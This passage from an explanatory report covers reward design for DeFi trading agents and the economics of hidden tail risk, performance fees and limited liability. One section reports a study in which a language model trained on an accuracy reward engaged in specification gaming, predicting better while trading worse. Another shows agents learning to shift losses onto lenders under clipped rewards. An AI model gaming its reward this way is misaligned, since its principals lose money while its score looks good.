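| LVR | $1,250 | $5,000 |
| Fees minus LVR | $250 | −$500 |

Rewarding an agent on fees alone would favor the volatile day, when its income triples but the pool loses money. Part of the extra volume may come from the arbitrageurs who cause the loss. The formula somewhat overstates their profit because Milionis and colleagues assume that arbitrageurs pay no fees or gas.

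Fee income can also rise because other people lose money. In the earlier sandwich attack, $57 of the agent's loss went to the pool. Heimbach, Schertenleib and Wattenhofer modelled suppliers choosing between a pool that prevents such attacks and one that doesn't. When about 10% of the trading came from people who ignored the risk of attack, suppliers tended to stay in the unprotected pool.

### Impermanent loss, LVR and market risk

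Some rewards subtract impermanent loss, the shortfall compared with holding the original tokens, instead of LVR. The two can differ greatly on any one price path. If ETH returns from $2,200 to $2,000, the pool buys back the 46.5 ETH for about $97,600 when they are worth about $93,100. This restores its original reserves, so its impermanent loss is zero. But the imaginary portfolio sold 46.5 ETH at $2,200 and bought them back at $2,000, earning about $9,300. The pool made the same trades at worse prices and earned nothing, so its LVR is about $9,300.

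If prices have no predictable trend, impermanent loss and LVR have the same average, but impermanent loss is much noisier because it also reflects which way the market moved. Milionis and colleagues measured the effect of market moves on returns for an ETH–USDC pool on Uniswap from August 2021 to July 2022. The pool's unadjusted return was −6.2% a year, with a standard deviation of 42%. After they subtracted the gains and losses from an ETH holding adjusted every minute, the return was 9.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.4%. Fees minus LVR, calculated separately, came to 8.2%.

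Movements in the price of ETH accounted for 99.991% of the variance in the pool's profit. A researcher studying what makes supplying liquidity profitable would need more than 11,000 times as much data to get the same precision from unadjusted profit as from profit adjusted for those movements. An agent that learns from unadjusted profit has to separate its own contribution from the same noise.

Fees minus LVR is therefore a good reward for a principal who hedges against changes in the price of ETH, or who has decided separately how much ETH to hold. It is incomplete for a principal who does neither, because that principal bears the market risk. The reward in *SAiFE-gym* is the change in the position's total value. This already includes both the market risk and the losses to arbitrageurs, so subtracting LVR would count those losses twice.

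### Two agents that supply liquidity

In newer pools, a supplier can limit its liquidity to a chosen price range. A narrow range earns a larger share of the fees while the price stays inside it, and nothing once the price leaves. It also loses more to arbitrageurs per dollar invested, and Milionis and colleagues show that this loss has no upper limit as the range shrinks. A reward based only on fees would therefore favour narrow ranges without counting their main cost.

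Xu and Brini (2025), in *Improving DeFi Accessibility through Efficient Liquidity Provisioning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a reward of fees minus LVR and the cost of moving its position. Although the reward subtracts LVR, the agent does not hedge, because they designed it for small investors who may not be able to hedge continuously. They repeatedly trained the agent on one period of market data and tested it on a later one. *RAmmStein* (Anchuri, 2026), which describes a different agent for the same task, reports that Xu and Brini's agent beat a passive supplier in most test periods.

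In Anchuri's tests on real price data, strategies that moved their liquidity too readily lost up to 8.4% to gas. Anchuri's agent earned a net return of 1.6% while moving 85% less often than a strategy that always followed the price. A reward should charge for gas at its current price, because a flat charge per move, as in *Adaptive Dueling Double Deep Q-networks in Uniswap V3 Replication and Extension* (2025), would make an agent move too often when gas is expensive.

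The reward in *Concentrated Liquidity Provision* subtracted impermanent loss instead of LVR, but the simulated price had no trend, so the average effect should have been the same. A second version also penalized the agent when its holdings of the risky asset were far from a target. The table shows results from 1,000 simulations for agents that always used a narrow range and began with 1,000 USDC. Each cell gives the mean profit, followed by the average result in the worst 5% of simulations.

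| Market | Basic reward | With holding penalty | Best fixed strategy by mean profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low volatility, cheap gas | 49.9 / 9.2 | 46.1 / 9.3 | 49.7 / 6.9 |
| Medium volatility and gas | 6.5 / −35.7 | 2.3 / −8.9 | 15.0 / −26.2 |
| High volatility, expensive gas | −0.1 / −52.7 | 0.0 / −0.2 | 0.1 / −56.2 |

In the medium market, the penalty reduced mean profit by about 4 USDC but improved the worst outcomes by about 27, a better trade-off than the CVaR penalties gave in Gautam's experiment. In the most volatile market, the penalized agents mostly learned not to supply liquidity, which was sensible because no strategy there earned a meaningful profit. The best fixed strategy in the medium market paid no gas, which gave it an unfair advantage.

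The agents trained and tested under the same market conditions, and the simulated price never jumped suddenly. So the results don't show how these agents would cope with an exploit or the collapse of a stablecoin.

### Rewarding correct predictions

Some designers avoid measuring profit by rewarding a trading model for correct predictions. Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025), in *The Losing Winner*, did this with a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The model received daily Bitcoin prices, trading volumes and technical indicators, and had to classify the next day's market as rising, falling or roughly flat. They first trained it on labelled historical examples, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus credit for using the required format.

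In *The Losing Winner*, the trained model predicted the market significantly more accurately than the original model but had a lower cumulative return in simulated trading. The paper attributes this to specification gaming, because the reward ignored both risk and the size of price movements. The experiment covered one small model and one asset, so it is evidence that better predictions can lead to worse trading, not that they usually do.

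An agent that gains $1 on each of nine days and loses $20 on the tenth is right 90% of the time but loses $11 overall. *An Adaptive Multi-Agent Bitcoin Trading System* (2025) describes the link between accuracy and profit as weak for Bitcoin, whose price fell by nearly 30% in one week of May 2021. A reward for accuracy would treat a wrong prediction about that week the same as one about a quiet week.

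Trading costs can turn a correct prediction into a loss. Nof1, which organized a crypto trading contest for language models, found that costs dominated the early results because the agents traded too often and took small gains "that fees erased" (quoted in Protos, *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*). If an agent correctly predicts a 0.5% rise but pays a 0.3% fee both to buy and to sell, it loses about 0.1%. That trade would earn the maximum reward for accuracy but a negative reward if the reward were based on the account balance after fees.

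## Does judging agents by their results favour hidden risk?

A bad strategy can look excellent, even after every fee is counted, if its main loss has not happened yet. *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (Lo, 2001) illustrated this with an invented hedge fund (a private fund with few restrictions on what it may trade). Lo named the fund Capital Decimation Partners and used real market prices from 1992 to 1999 to calculate what it would have earned. The table compares the fund with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

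| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Months with a loss | 6 of 96 | 36 of 96 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Value of $100 million after eight years | $2.7 billion | $367 million |

Lo's fund only sold put options on the index. A put option obliges its seller to pay the amount by which the index ends below a set price, so selling one is like selling insurance against a market fall. The fund's options lasted up to three months and paid out only if the index fell by more than about 7%. Most of them expired without a payout, and the fund kept what the buyers had paid.

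In December 1991, when the index was at 387, the fund had $10 million in capital and sold 2,300 contracts that required it to pay the buyers if the index fell below 360. If the index had ended at about 312, a fall of 19%, the payout would have taken all of the fund's money. A fall that large never happened. The fund lost 32% in August and September 1998, when the index lost 14%, but prices recovered and the fund finished the year up 87%.

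A reader of the economics blog Econbrowser noticed that Lo's list of trades overstates the 1992 profit by about $755,000 out of $4.7 million. The fund would still be far ahead of the index that year after correcting this.

A fund exposed to rare large losses can last long enough to convince almost anyone that it is sound. *Tail Risk and Short-Term Capital Management*, a set of course notes, follows a hypothetical fund of this kind and restarts it each time it fails. It failed in August 1998, October 2008 and March 2020. The version that failed in 2020 had lasted more than 11 years, and its assets peaked two months before it failed.

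### Matching a skilled manager's record without skill

Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, turned this kind of example into a theorem. They measure a manager against a benchmark, such as government bonds or a share index. The excess growth factor, x, is the fund's growth in a period divided by the benchmark's, so a manager who beats the benchmark by 10% has an x of 1.10. A manager with no skill can produce any sequence of factors of 1 or more, over T periods, with a probability of at least

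1/x₁ × 1/x₂ × … × 1/x_T

Matching a manager who is 10% ahead every year for five years therefore succeeds at least 1/1.10⁵ = 62% of the time.

The proof builds the record one period at a time. For a $100 million fund and an x of 1.10, leaving out the benchmark's own return, it works like this:

1. The manager puts the $100 million in the benchmark.
2. The manager picks an event with a 1 in 11 chance, such as a sharp move in share prices, and sells options that pay $110 million in total if it happens. At a fair price, the buyers pay $10 million.
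3. The manager invests that $10 million too. The fund now holds $110 million, exactly enough to cover the options.
4. If the event does not happen, the fund is 10% ahead. If it does, the buyers take everything.

For any x, the manager picks an event with probability 1 − 1/x, so the fund survives the period with probability 1/x. If the manager repeats the bet, the survival probabilities multiply. The fund gains nothing on average, since a 10/11 chance of having $110 million is worth $100 million. The theorem includes the words "at least" because buyers often pay more than a fair price for insurance, which lets the manager reach the same target with a smaller chance of ruin.

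A manager can match a skilled rival's returns without knowing how the rival earns them. More frequent reporting doesn't help investors. Foster and Young show that a manager who has to match the rival's record every day is as likely to last the year as one who has to match it less often, because each daily bet is so small.

| Excess return per year | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 20 years |
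|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

Pool B is the same kind of bet at worse odds. With Pool A as the benchmark, a clean year in B has an x of 1.12/1.05, or about 1.067. Foster and Young's manager could match that with a 6.25% chance of ruin, the level at which the two pools would have the same expected return. Pool B's chance of ruin is 10%.

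Modest returns are the hardest to judge. In *The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector*, Noe and Young (2012) imagine an investor who initially thinks a manager is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. If the manager beats the market by 8% every year, the investor would need about 38 years of returns to be 95% sure that the manager is skilled.

The theorem shows what an unskilled manager can do, but it doesn't show how many do it. Foster and Young cite Agarwal and Naik (2004), who found that the returns of many equity hedge funds resemble those from selling put options. Foster and Young acknowledge that this does not prove the managers pursue such a strategy deliberately.

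### High-water marks and deferred bonuses

Hedge fund managers typically collect a yearly fee of 1% to 2% of the fund and a bonus of 20% of returns above a benchmark. Many contracts add a high-water mark, which allows a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous peak. This stops a manager from collecting twice for the same gain when the fund falls and recovers. But a fund that rises every year until it collapses keeps reaching new peaks, so the rule never withholds a bonus.

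High-water marks have protected investors less than their contracts would lead them to expect, even against ordinary losses. In *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees*, Bendavid, Birru and Rossi found that over 22 years hedge funds collected about 50% of their combined profits as incentive fees, although the average contract rate was about 20%. They attribute the gap to contracts that reward gains without penalising losses, investors who chased past returns, and funds that closed while they were below their peak.

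Deferring the bonus gives a hidden loss more time to appear, but an unskilled manager can still expect a large payment. Suppose such a manager runs a $100 million fund for ten years, adds a fake 10% a year to a benchmark that grows by 5%, and receives the bonus only at the end. The fund has a 38.6% chance of lasting that long. If it does, it holds about $352 million after yearly fees, and the manager receives a bonus of $43.3 million, which Foster and Young mistakenly call the expected bonus. Averaged over all outcomes, the bonus is about $16.7 million.

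Deferral does so little because the fake gains compound while the manager waits, which offsets the growing chance of collapse. Noe and Young give the example of a trader who beats the market by 5% a year but has a 5% chance each year of losing everything. A yearly bonus of 20% of the excess pays 1% of the fund for each year without a collapse. A single bonus after five years pays about 5.5% of the starting fund, and the trader has a 77% chance of getting it. If each yearly bonus is 1% of the starting fund, the expected total is about 4.3% under either arrangement.

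A deferred bonus works better against a loss that has already happened but hasn't reached the accounts. If Pool B's borrowers have stopped repaying and the write-off comes in month 18, a principal who waits until month 19 will see it. But each year brings a new chance of an exploit, so a principal who waits five years still has to judge the agent on whether one happened to occur.

### Clawbacks and penalties

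Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, prove that unskilled managers can capture a substantial share of the fees meant for skilled ones, even when contracts include deferred pay, outright penalties or clawbacks, which let investors take back a bonus after later losses. No payment scheme based only on past returns can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones.

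The earlier paper explains why even a large penalty doesn't drive the unskilled managers away. Investors can be sure of collecting a penalty only if the manager sets the money aside in advance, and that is costly for a skilled manager too.

Suppose the penalty for a collapse is $10 million and the manager has to leave that amount in an account that earns only the benchmark return. A skilled manager who could have beaten the benchmark by 10% gives up $1 million a year, so takes the job only if the fee is higher. An unskilled manager who copies the same record has a 10/11 chance of earning the fee and a 1/11 chance of losing the $10 million, so the gamble is also profitable on average only if the fee is above $1 million. Raising the penalty raises both minimum fees equally, so any contract that deters unskilled managers also deters skilled ones.

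This argument assumes that managers care only about their average gain. A manager who dislikes risk would find the gamble less attractive, though Foster and Young reply that such a manager could run several funds with independent bets. It also assumes that the skilled manager could have earned 10% more on the money set aside. If the skilled manager's strategy has no room for another $10 million, setting that money aside costs less, and a penalty could then deter unskilled managers without deterring skilled ones. Noe and Young conclude that when there is a limit to what managers can be made to lose, only severe personal penalties are effective.

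### The strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio

Investors often judge a fund by its Sharpe ratio instead of its return, hoping to penalize risk. In *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) worked out which strategy maximizes the ratio when a manager with no special skill can trade options freely. Its returns include no very large gains and have a fat left tail, meaning very large losses are more likely than a bell curve would suggest.

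The Sharpe ratio treats an unusually good year as risk, because a big gain raises the standard deviation as well as the average. Goetzmann and colleagues imagine an analyst who always knows which half of the companies in an industry will do better over the coming year. Betting on that half against the other would have made money every year from 1981 to 1999, with an average return of about 64% in a typical industry. But because the size of the gain varied from year to year, the Sharpe ratio for some industries would have been only about 2.5, not much higher than that of Capital Decimation Partners.

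A manager can therefore raise the ratio by selling the chance of very large gains. Selling insurance against large losses raises it further, because buyers pay well for that protection. For each possible outcome, the best strategy's return above the safe rate is

average + γ × (1 − priced probability / true probability)

The priced probability is the probability implied by option prices, and γ is a positive number that sets the size of the bets. In outcomes that are expensive to insure against, the priced probability is well above the true one and the strategy takes a large loss. The gain in a good outcome can't exceed the average plus γ, however low its price.

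The table applies the formula to an invented market in which the index and the best strategy both return 1% above the safe rate on average.

| Outcome | True probability | Priced probability | Index | Highest-Sharpe strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market falls | 5% | 10% | −11% | −15.7% |
| Ordinary year | 70% | 70% | −1% | 1.0% |
| Market rises | 25% | 20% | 9% | 4.3% |

The index has a true Sharpe ratio of 0.20, and the strategy's is only slightly higher, at 0.24. In a long record with no market fall, the index's ratio would be 0.37 and the strategy's would be 1.28. Most of the strategy's apparent advantage in such a record comes from the missing loss.

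Goetzmann and colleagues describe a fund that seems to have worked this way. Integral Investment Management, based in Dallas, boasted of the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry in 1998. It appears to have sold put options on American share indices. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

Foster and Young note in the 2010 paper that some performance measures can't be manipulated. For example, if a measure averages a risk-averse utility over the fund's returns, an unskilled manager can't raise the expected score by adding fairly priced bets. But the manager can still score highly on a particular record if the loss doesn't occur in it.

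### Changing the date of pay

Skilled managers may also be tempted to take hidden risks. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* (Makarov and Plantin, 2015) models managers who can pass up trades that are good on average and instead make bad ones that temporarily improve their reputation. The best way to do this is to take on hidden tail risk, the risk of a rare and very large loss. Managers are more likely to do this when they are impatient, when their skill works equally well with larger sums, and when that skill earns a high profit per unit of risk.

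Managers are tempted to gamble because an excellent reputation raises their future pay by more than a poor one lowers it. Suppose a manager's future pay is worth $2 million with an average reputation, $10 million with an excellent one and nothing with a poor one. A bet with an even chance of making the reputation excellent or poor is worth $5 million on average, so the manager gambles. If an excellent reputation were worth only $4 million, the bet would be worth $2 million on average and the manager would have no reason to take it.

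An earlier version of *Rewarding Trading Skills Without Inducing Gambling* reduces the prize by having traders commit to leave part of their future excess returns to investors if they prove highly skilled. If traders can't make that commitment, investors do best to overpay those who prove unskilled, which presumably gives a trader with a weak reputation something to lose. The published version's contracts adjust pay dates to the manager's cumulative performance instead of fixing one delay for everyone.

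This does not contradict Foster and Young's theorem. A contract can remove a skilled manager's reason to gamble without revealing which managers are skilled.

When a principal holds a contest among software agents and gives all the capital to the top one, first place is worth far more than second, so developers have a strong reason to enter agents that take hidden risks. If the principal instead increases an agent's capital gradually as its record lengthens, a single good quarter is worth less.

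### What public positions reveal

Foster and Young argue that skilled managers need to offer investors more than a track record, such as verifiable risk information and more openness about their strategies. According to *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, deferred bonuses and clawbacks cannot eliminate gaming unless investors can also see managers' positions and strategies.

Public blockchains automatically reveal some of the risks an agent is taking. A principal can check an agent's deposits at any time without relying on the agent's reports, and can see whether it has borrowed money or concentrated its holdings. If Capital Decimation Partners had sold its options through public programs, anyone could have seen what it would owe after a market fall.

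Visible positions let the principal judge a decision before its result is known. If the ledger shows a deposit in Pool B, the principal can subtract the expected-loss charge at once. But the ledger doesn't contain the 10% probability used to calculate that charge. A hedge fund manager who sells put options knows the risk and can disclose it to investors. If a lending pool has an undiscovered flaw, however, the agent, its developer and the pool's programmers may all be unaware of the danger, in which case none of them can disclose it.

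Visible positions can also be hard to interpret. Lo invented another fund, Capital Decimation Partners II, which held 500 securities. In one of them, the fund bought more as the price fell and sold as it rose. When the price dropped from $40.25 to $36.50 in a week, its holding went from 5,850 shares to 33,013. The trades were designed to reproduce the gains and losses from selling a put option with a strike price of $25, although they looked like ordinary bargain hunting. An investor could have read every trade without realizing that the fund was, in effect, selling insurance against a crash. A principal who could see an agent's trades on a blockchain would therefore also need its trading rule.

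A public wallet may also show only part of a developer's activity. The developer could have loans or bets on a private exchange that don't appear on the ledger. They could also run the same risky strategy in ten wallets, each using a different pool, and advertise only one that survived. That wallet's record would be genuine and fully public, but the principal couldn't judge it without knowing about the other nine.

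### Selection without deception

Foster and Young point out that investors lose about the same amount whether a manager is a fraud or sincerely believes in a skill that doesn't exist. The theorem is about returns, so it also applies to a program with no beliefs about its skill. Selecting agents by their results can favour hidden risk even if no developer intended to take any.

Suppose a leaderboard ranks 100 lending agents by total return. Ninety of them use Pool A. The other ten each use a different pool like B, and each of those pools has an independent 10% chance of an exploit every year. After one year, about nine of the ten risky agents have earned 12% and share first place. The winner is almost certainly one of them, but its expected return for the next year is 0.8%. Running the contest for longer removes some risky agents, but any that remain still lead. The chance that all ten have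 failed reaches one half only after about 26 years.

A high Sharpe ratio that comes from ordinary luck falls much faster over time than one that comes from hidden risk. Lo calculated that the best of 30 funds with no skill would show an average Sharpe ratio of 2.04 in a single period. If that period is one year, judging the same funds over eight years would lower the best fund's average to about 0.72. Capital Decimation Partners still had a ratio of 1.94 over eight years.

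A backtest, which runs a strategy on past market data, can produce the same result on a larger scale. If the data contain no crash, the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio may behave like a seller of put options, even if nobody intended this. A perfect simulator would not entirely solve the problem, because in the invented market above, the strategy with the fat left tail has the highest Sharpe ratio even when it is calculated with the true probabilities.

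Selection can favour a hidden risk only if some candidate takes it. If every entrant may use only Pool A, no agent that uses Pool B can top the leaderboard. Foster and Young's theorem also relies on a market where managers can sell almost any bet at a fair price, while a lending agent can choose only among existing pools. The chance of selecting an agent with hidden risk therefore grows with the number of candidates and the range of things they may trade.

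The result about penalties does not apply to the software itself, because it depends on skilled managers refusing a contract that ties up too much of their money. A program has no money of its own and can't refuse, so a designer can subtract any amount from its reward after a collapse without driving away good agents. But like any extra weight on losses, the penalty has no effect on a record without a collapse.

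A principal can also test a program on events that haven't happened, which is impossible with a human manager. A simulated 20% fall in the index would have bankrupted Capital Decimation Partners on its first position.

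## What makes an agent prevent a loss that others bear?

An agent that knows how to prevent a loss may still not do so if prevention takes time or money and someone else bears the loss. In economic models, where the agent is a person or a firm, a fine or a lawsuit only partly corrects this, because nobody can collect more than the agent owns. Economists call this limited liability.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a party with $30,000 that might cause $100,000 of harm. To that party, a judgment of $100,000 is no worse than one of $30,000. Suppose the party could spend $500 on a precaution that lowers the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. The precaution would prevent $1,000 of expected harm but reduce the party's expected liability by only $300, so the party skips it.

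Limited liability also leads people to take up activities they should avoid. In another of Shavell's examples, an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage, because the company can't lose more than it has.

A court can strengthen the incentive to take care by making the party pay only if it was careless. The $500 precaution then saves the party its entire expected payment of $600 (2% × $30,000), so it is worth buying. But the court has to find out whether the party took the precaution. A careful party also pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it may take up a risky activity too readily.

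### Rare losses and hidden effort

Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, in *Large Risks, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard*, ask what a principal can do when nobody can observe the agent's care. Their agent runs a project that earns a steady profit but occasionally suffers a large loss, which the principal has to pay. For each unit of the project's size:

- A loss costs the principal C.
- Losses happen at a rate of λ per year if the agent makes an effort to prevent them, and λ + Δλ if it shirks.
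- Shirking gives the agent a private benefit of B per year, such as the time it saves.

The agent starts with no money, so the principal can't fine it. The principal can only promise future pay and withdraw some of it after a loss. Over a short time, dt, shirking gains the agent B × dt and raises the chance of a loss by Δλ × dt. If each loss lowers the agent's expected future pay by H, effort is at least as good as shirking when

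H × Δλ ≥ B, or H ≥ B/Δλ = b

Suppose shirking gains the agent B = 2 a year and raises the expected number of losses by Δλ = 0.1 a year, and each loss costs the principal C = 100. Shirking then costs the principal an expected 0.1 × 100 = 10 a year, so the principal wants effort. To get it, the principal has to cut the agent's expected future pay by at least b = 2/0.1 = 20 after a loss.

The agent doesn't have to bear the full loss of 100, because b depends on how much effort lowers the rate of losses, not on C. If effort lowered that rate by only 0.025 a year, b would be 80, because the agent's choice would then have little effect on whether it was penalized. The agent must also have b to lose, so a principal who hires an agent with no money has to promise it at least 20 in future pay for each unit of size.

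### Probation, delayed pay and a smaller project

Suppose the agent expects future pay worth 30 today from a project of size 1. A loss reduces this to 10. Another loss could follow at once, and deterring shirking on a full-sized project would require a further cut of 20, but only 10 is left. The principal therefore has to halve the project. This also halves the benefit from shirking, so the threat of losing the remaining 10 is enough to deter it.

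In general, if w is the agent's expected future pay per unit of size before the loss, the share of the project that survives is (w − b)/b, capped at 1.

| Future pay before the loss | After the loss | Share of the project that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 100% |
| 40 | 20 | 100% |
| 30 | 10 | 50% |
| 24 | 4 | 20% |

The principal closes part of the project only when w is below 2b, which is 40 here. Closing part of a profitable project destroys value, whereas taking back promised pay only transfers it from the agent to the principal. Biais and colleagues assume that the closed part has no resale value. A lending fund can often withdraw its deposits in full, so shrinking it may cost only the interest it gives up.

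After a loss, the agent works on probation without pay while its promised pay grows. Suppose losses happen at a rate of 0.05 a year when the agent makes an effort, and the agent discounts future pay at 10% a year. Its promised pay per unit of size then grows by 10% a year, plus 0.05 × 20 = 1 a year to compensate for the risk of another cut of 20.

An agent whose project has just been halved has 20 per unit of size. If the project doesn't grow, the agent needs about 5.1 years without a loss to get back to 40, the level at which another loss would no longer shrink the project. The chance of avoiding a loss for that long is about 77%. If a loss came after two years, the principal would have to cut the project to a third of its remaining size, or a sixth of the original.

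If the agent avoids losses for long enough, its promised pay reaches a threshold and the principal starts paying a steady wage, which stops at the next loss. Delaying pay costs the principal money because the agent is less patient than the principal, so the promised pay has to grow faster than the principal's own money. But the delay lets the principal cancel pay that it couldn't take back once paid. Biais and colleagues show that each cut to the promised pay should be no larger than b, because a larger cut would make a later reduction in scale more likely.

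A larger project makes shirking more tempting, so the project may expand only after a good enough record, unless expansion is very cheap. Expansion starts before wages do. If the project can grow only very slowly, it shrinks to nothing in the long run. In this example, if expansion is cheap, a maximum growth rate above about 1.9% a year is enough for growth to outweigh the cuts.

The contract assumes that the principal knows B and Δλ, sees every loss and can commit to the terms permanently. For a lending fund, Δλ, the amount by which care lowers the chance of an exploit, is at least as hard to estimate as p. The contract also assumes that the agent can prevent losses. It is meant to motivate a capable agent, whereas the schemes that Foster and Young studied were meant to distinguish capable agents from incapable ones.

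### Disaster risk, deferral rules and severance

An agent with little left to lose may stop avoiding disasters. *Risking Other People's Money*, by DeMarzo, Livdan and Tchistyi, studies managers who can shirk, divert money, or raise short-term profit by accepting a small chance of disaster. Investors can discourage that gamble by promising the manager more pay, but they have to reduce the promised pay after poor results to discourage shirking. Even under the best contract, a manager with poor enough results will take the disaster risk.

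A large bonus for surviving an identifiable disaster can make the gamble less attractive. An exploit is easy to identify on a public ledger, so a principal could reward agents that had stayed out of the exploited pool. The bonus wouldn't deter a manager from gambling if their record was already too poor to qualify for it.

Laws that require delayed pay don't always make managers more careful. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022), in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, model the rules that regulators have imposed on bankers. A moderate mandatory delay reliably increases effort on managing risk only if the manager could earn enough elsewhere. Otherwise, its effect depends on how quickly information about the risk arrives. A very long one always backfires in their model. Banks can change other parts of the contract in response, so a delay that works in a freely chosen contract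 may not work as a legal minimum.

A principal may also do best to pay an agent to stop working. *Golden parachutes under the threat of accidents* (Possamaï and Rossato, 2024) models accidents of varying size and an agent who dislikes risk. The principal can retire the agent on a pension or end the contract with a single payment. If the agent is less patient than the principal, ending the contract is never the best form of severance when accidents are small. When they are large, either form can be best, depending on how much the principal has already promised the agent.

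Possamaï and Rossato couldn't determine whether severance is part of the best contract when effort is hidden. They did find that small accidents can do disproportionate damage. In one case, accidents that each cost 2.5% of the project's average value halved what the project was worth to the principal.

### The program and its operator

Limited liability doesn't apply to a program's reward because the designer can make it as negative as they like, but two common shortcuts restore a lower limit.

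Clipping replaces any reward outside a set range with the nearest value inside it. Designers do this to keep extreme rewards from destabilizing training. If the designer clips all losses at $30, Pool B appears to earn 0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $30 = $7.80, which is more than Pool A's $5. Any limit below $58 makes B look better. The program then resembles Shavell's party with $30,000, except that the designer can remove the limit on its losses. Dividing all rewards by the same number also keeps them small, without changing which pool is better.

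The other shortcut is to end an episode when the agent's account reaches zero. Suppose an agent has $20 of its own and borrows $80 at 5% interest. It puts the full $100 in one pool. If it chooses Pool B and that pool is exploited, the episode ends and the agent loses $20. The table shows the average gain for each party.

| | Agent's account | Lender | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool A | $1.00 | $4.00 | $5.00 |
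| Pool B | $5.20 | −$4.40 | $0.80 |

The agent learns to choose B because the lender bears most of the loss. If the simulator subtracted the unpaid $84 from the agent's final reward, B's average would be −$3.20 and the agent would choose A.

The formula for b also applies to a program whose reward charges it for precautions. Suppose checking a pool's code costs $2 a year and lowers the agent's chance of a loss from an exploit by 10 percentage points. The agent will learn to make the checks only if an exploit lowers its reward by more than $20. If its reward had a floor of −$15, it would learn to skip them. But a designer can log everything the program does, so they can simply require the checks.

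The effort of the operator, the person or company that builds and runs the program, is harder to observe. Suppose an operator manages $50 million of customers' money. It has $1 million of its own and expects future fees worth $5 million today, all of which it would lose if the fund collapsed. Thorough testing would cost $300,000 a year and lower the yearly chance of a total loss from 2% to 1%. This would save customers $500,000 a year on average but save the operator only 1% of $6 million, or $60,000. Testing would pay for the operator only if it had at least $300,000/0.01 = $30 million at risk.

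Reducing the fund's size might not give its operator more reason to test the program. Biais and colleagues assume that the benefit from shirking shrinks in proportion to the project, but testing a program costs about the same whether it manages $10 million or $50 million, so the operator of a smaller fund would save about as much by skipping the tests. A smaller fund does still limit how much customers can lose.

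A fine on the operator doesn't change the program until someone retrains or replaces it. The operator also chooses the program's reward, and loses no money when that reward includes a penalty. If the operator's fees depend on the yield it advertises, it may reward the program for interest alone, which benefits the operator at the customers' expense.

### Treasuries that gained while token holders lost

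Many operators of DeFi agents have raised money by selling a token to the public. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu and colleagues compared the results of 11 agent projects on the Solana blockchain with those of their token holders. The data began in October 2024 and covered 925,323 holders. By the end of February 2026, the projects had gained a combined $34.3 million on the funds they managed, most of it unrealized, while token holders had lost a combined $191.7 million.

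Each treasury held a collection of tokens, while the public held the project's own token, whose price depended mainly on what other buyers would pay, so the treasuries did not simply take the holders' money. The treasury of the largest project, Eliza, never held more than about $23 million, but the market value of the project's token peaked at $2.7 billion. Doubling the treasury would have added less than 1% of that peak value.

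Results also varied among projects. At Aiccelerate DAO, the treasury gained while holders lost heavily. At Truth Terminal, the treasury lost money while holders gained $24.1 million, and at Zerebro both gained. Yu and colleagues conclude only that treasury gains did not reliably reach token holders. Among holders, the top 1% of profitable wallets made $1.81 billion, or 81.4% of all gains, while 62.2% of all wallets lost money.

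These totals are approximate because Yu and colleagues inferred trades from daily balance changes, so they could not distinguish a purchase from a gift or a transfer between two wallets with the same owner. They give holders' peak combined gains as $2.4 billion in one place and $3.85 billion in another. The treasuries' gains may be hard to turn into cash, because most treasuries held mainly tokens with a total market value below $10 million.

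It is also unclear how much of the trading the agents did themselves. In ElizaOS, the framework behind seven of the 11 projects, trading is an optional add-on, and the public can't see how an operator has configured a particular agent. The ElizaOS team told the researchers that language models could not trade well without human insight. The team behind Virtuals, another large framework, said that few of its agents had advanced trading abilities. Models have improved since then, but we can't tell from these results how well autonomous agents traded during those months.

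The study is better evidence about operators' incentives. An operator that sells tokens can raise money before its agent has earned anything, and it doesn't have to repay the buyers if the agent later trades poorly. Yu and colleagues suggest several ways to connect fundraising to trading performance, including letting holders exchange their tokens for a share of the treasury. That would give holders a claim on the agent's results, but the operator could still lose other people's money without losing much of its own.

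### Stakes

One remedy is to require the operator to put up a stake, money it forfeits after a loss. The operator in the earlier example has $6 million to lose and needs $30 million at risk, so it would have to raise another $24 million. This is less than the $50 million its customers could lose, but far more than the operator owns.

A large required stake would exclude many good operators as well as careless ones. For this reason, Shavell (2005) proves in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, the best minimum is always below the full harm. In one example, an activity has a 10% chance of causing harm of 100, however careful people are. A third of people would gain 15 from it and the rest would gain 5. The expected harm is 10, so only those who would gain 15 should take part.

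The best asset requirement in that example is 50. A person with 50 to lose faces an expected payment of at least 5, enough to deter anyone who would gain only 5. But the requirement also excludes people who would gain 15 but have less than 50. If the law instead required everyone to have assets and insurance totalling the full loss of 100, anyone with 10 could afford the premium, and only those who would gain 15 would choose to pay it.

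A stake can also encourage risk-taking once the operator has lost most of it, because the operator is then in the same position as the poorly performing managers in DeMarzo and colleagues' model. The principal can reduce this danger by requiring the operator to refill the stake or stop trading. If the operator borrows the stake, the lender bears some of the loss.

The stake should not consist of the operator's own token, because a collapse that harms customers would probably make the token nearly worthless too. The tokens that Yu and colleagues studied fell by 93% on average from their highest prices. A $24 million stake that fell that far would be worth about $1.7 million.

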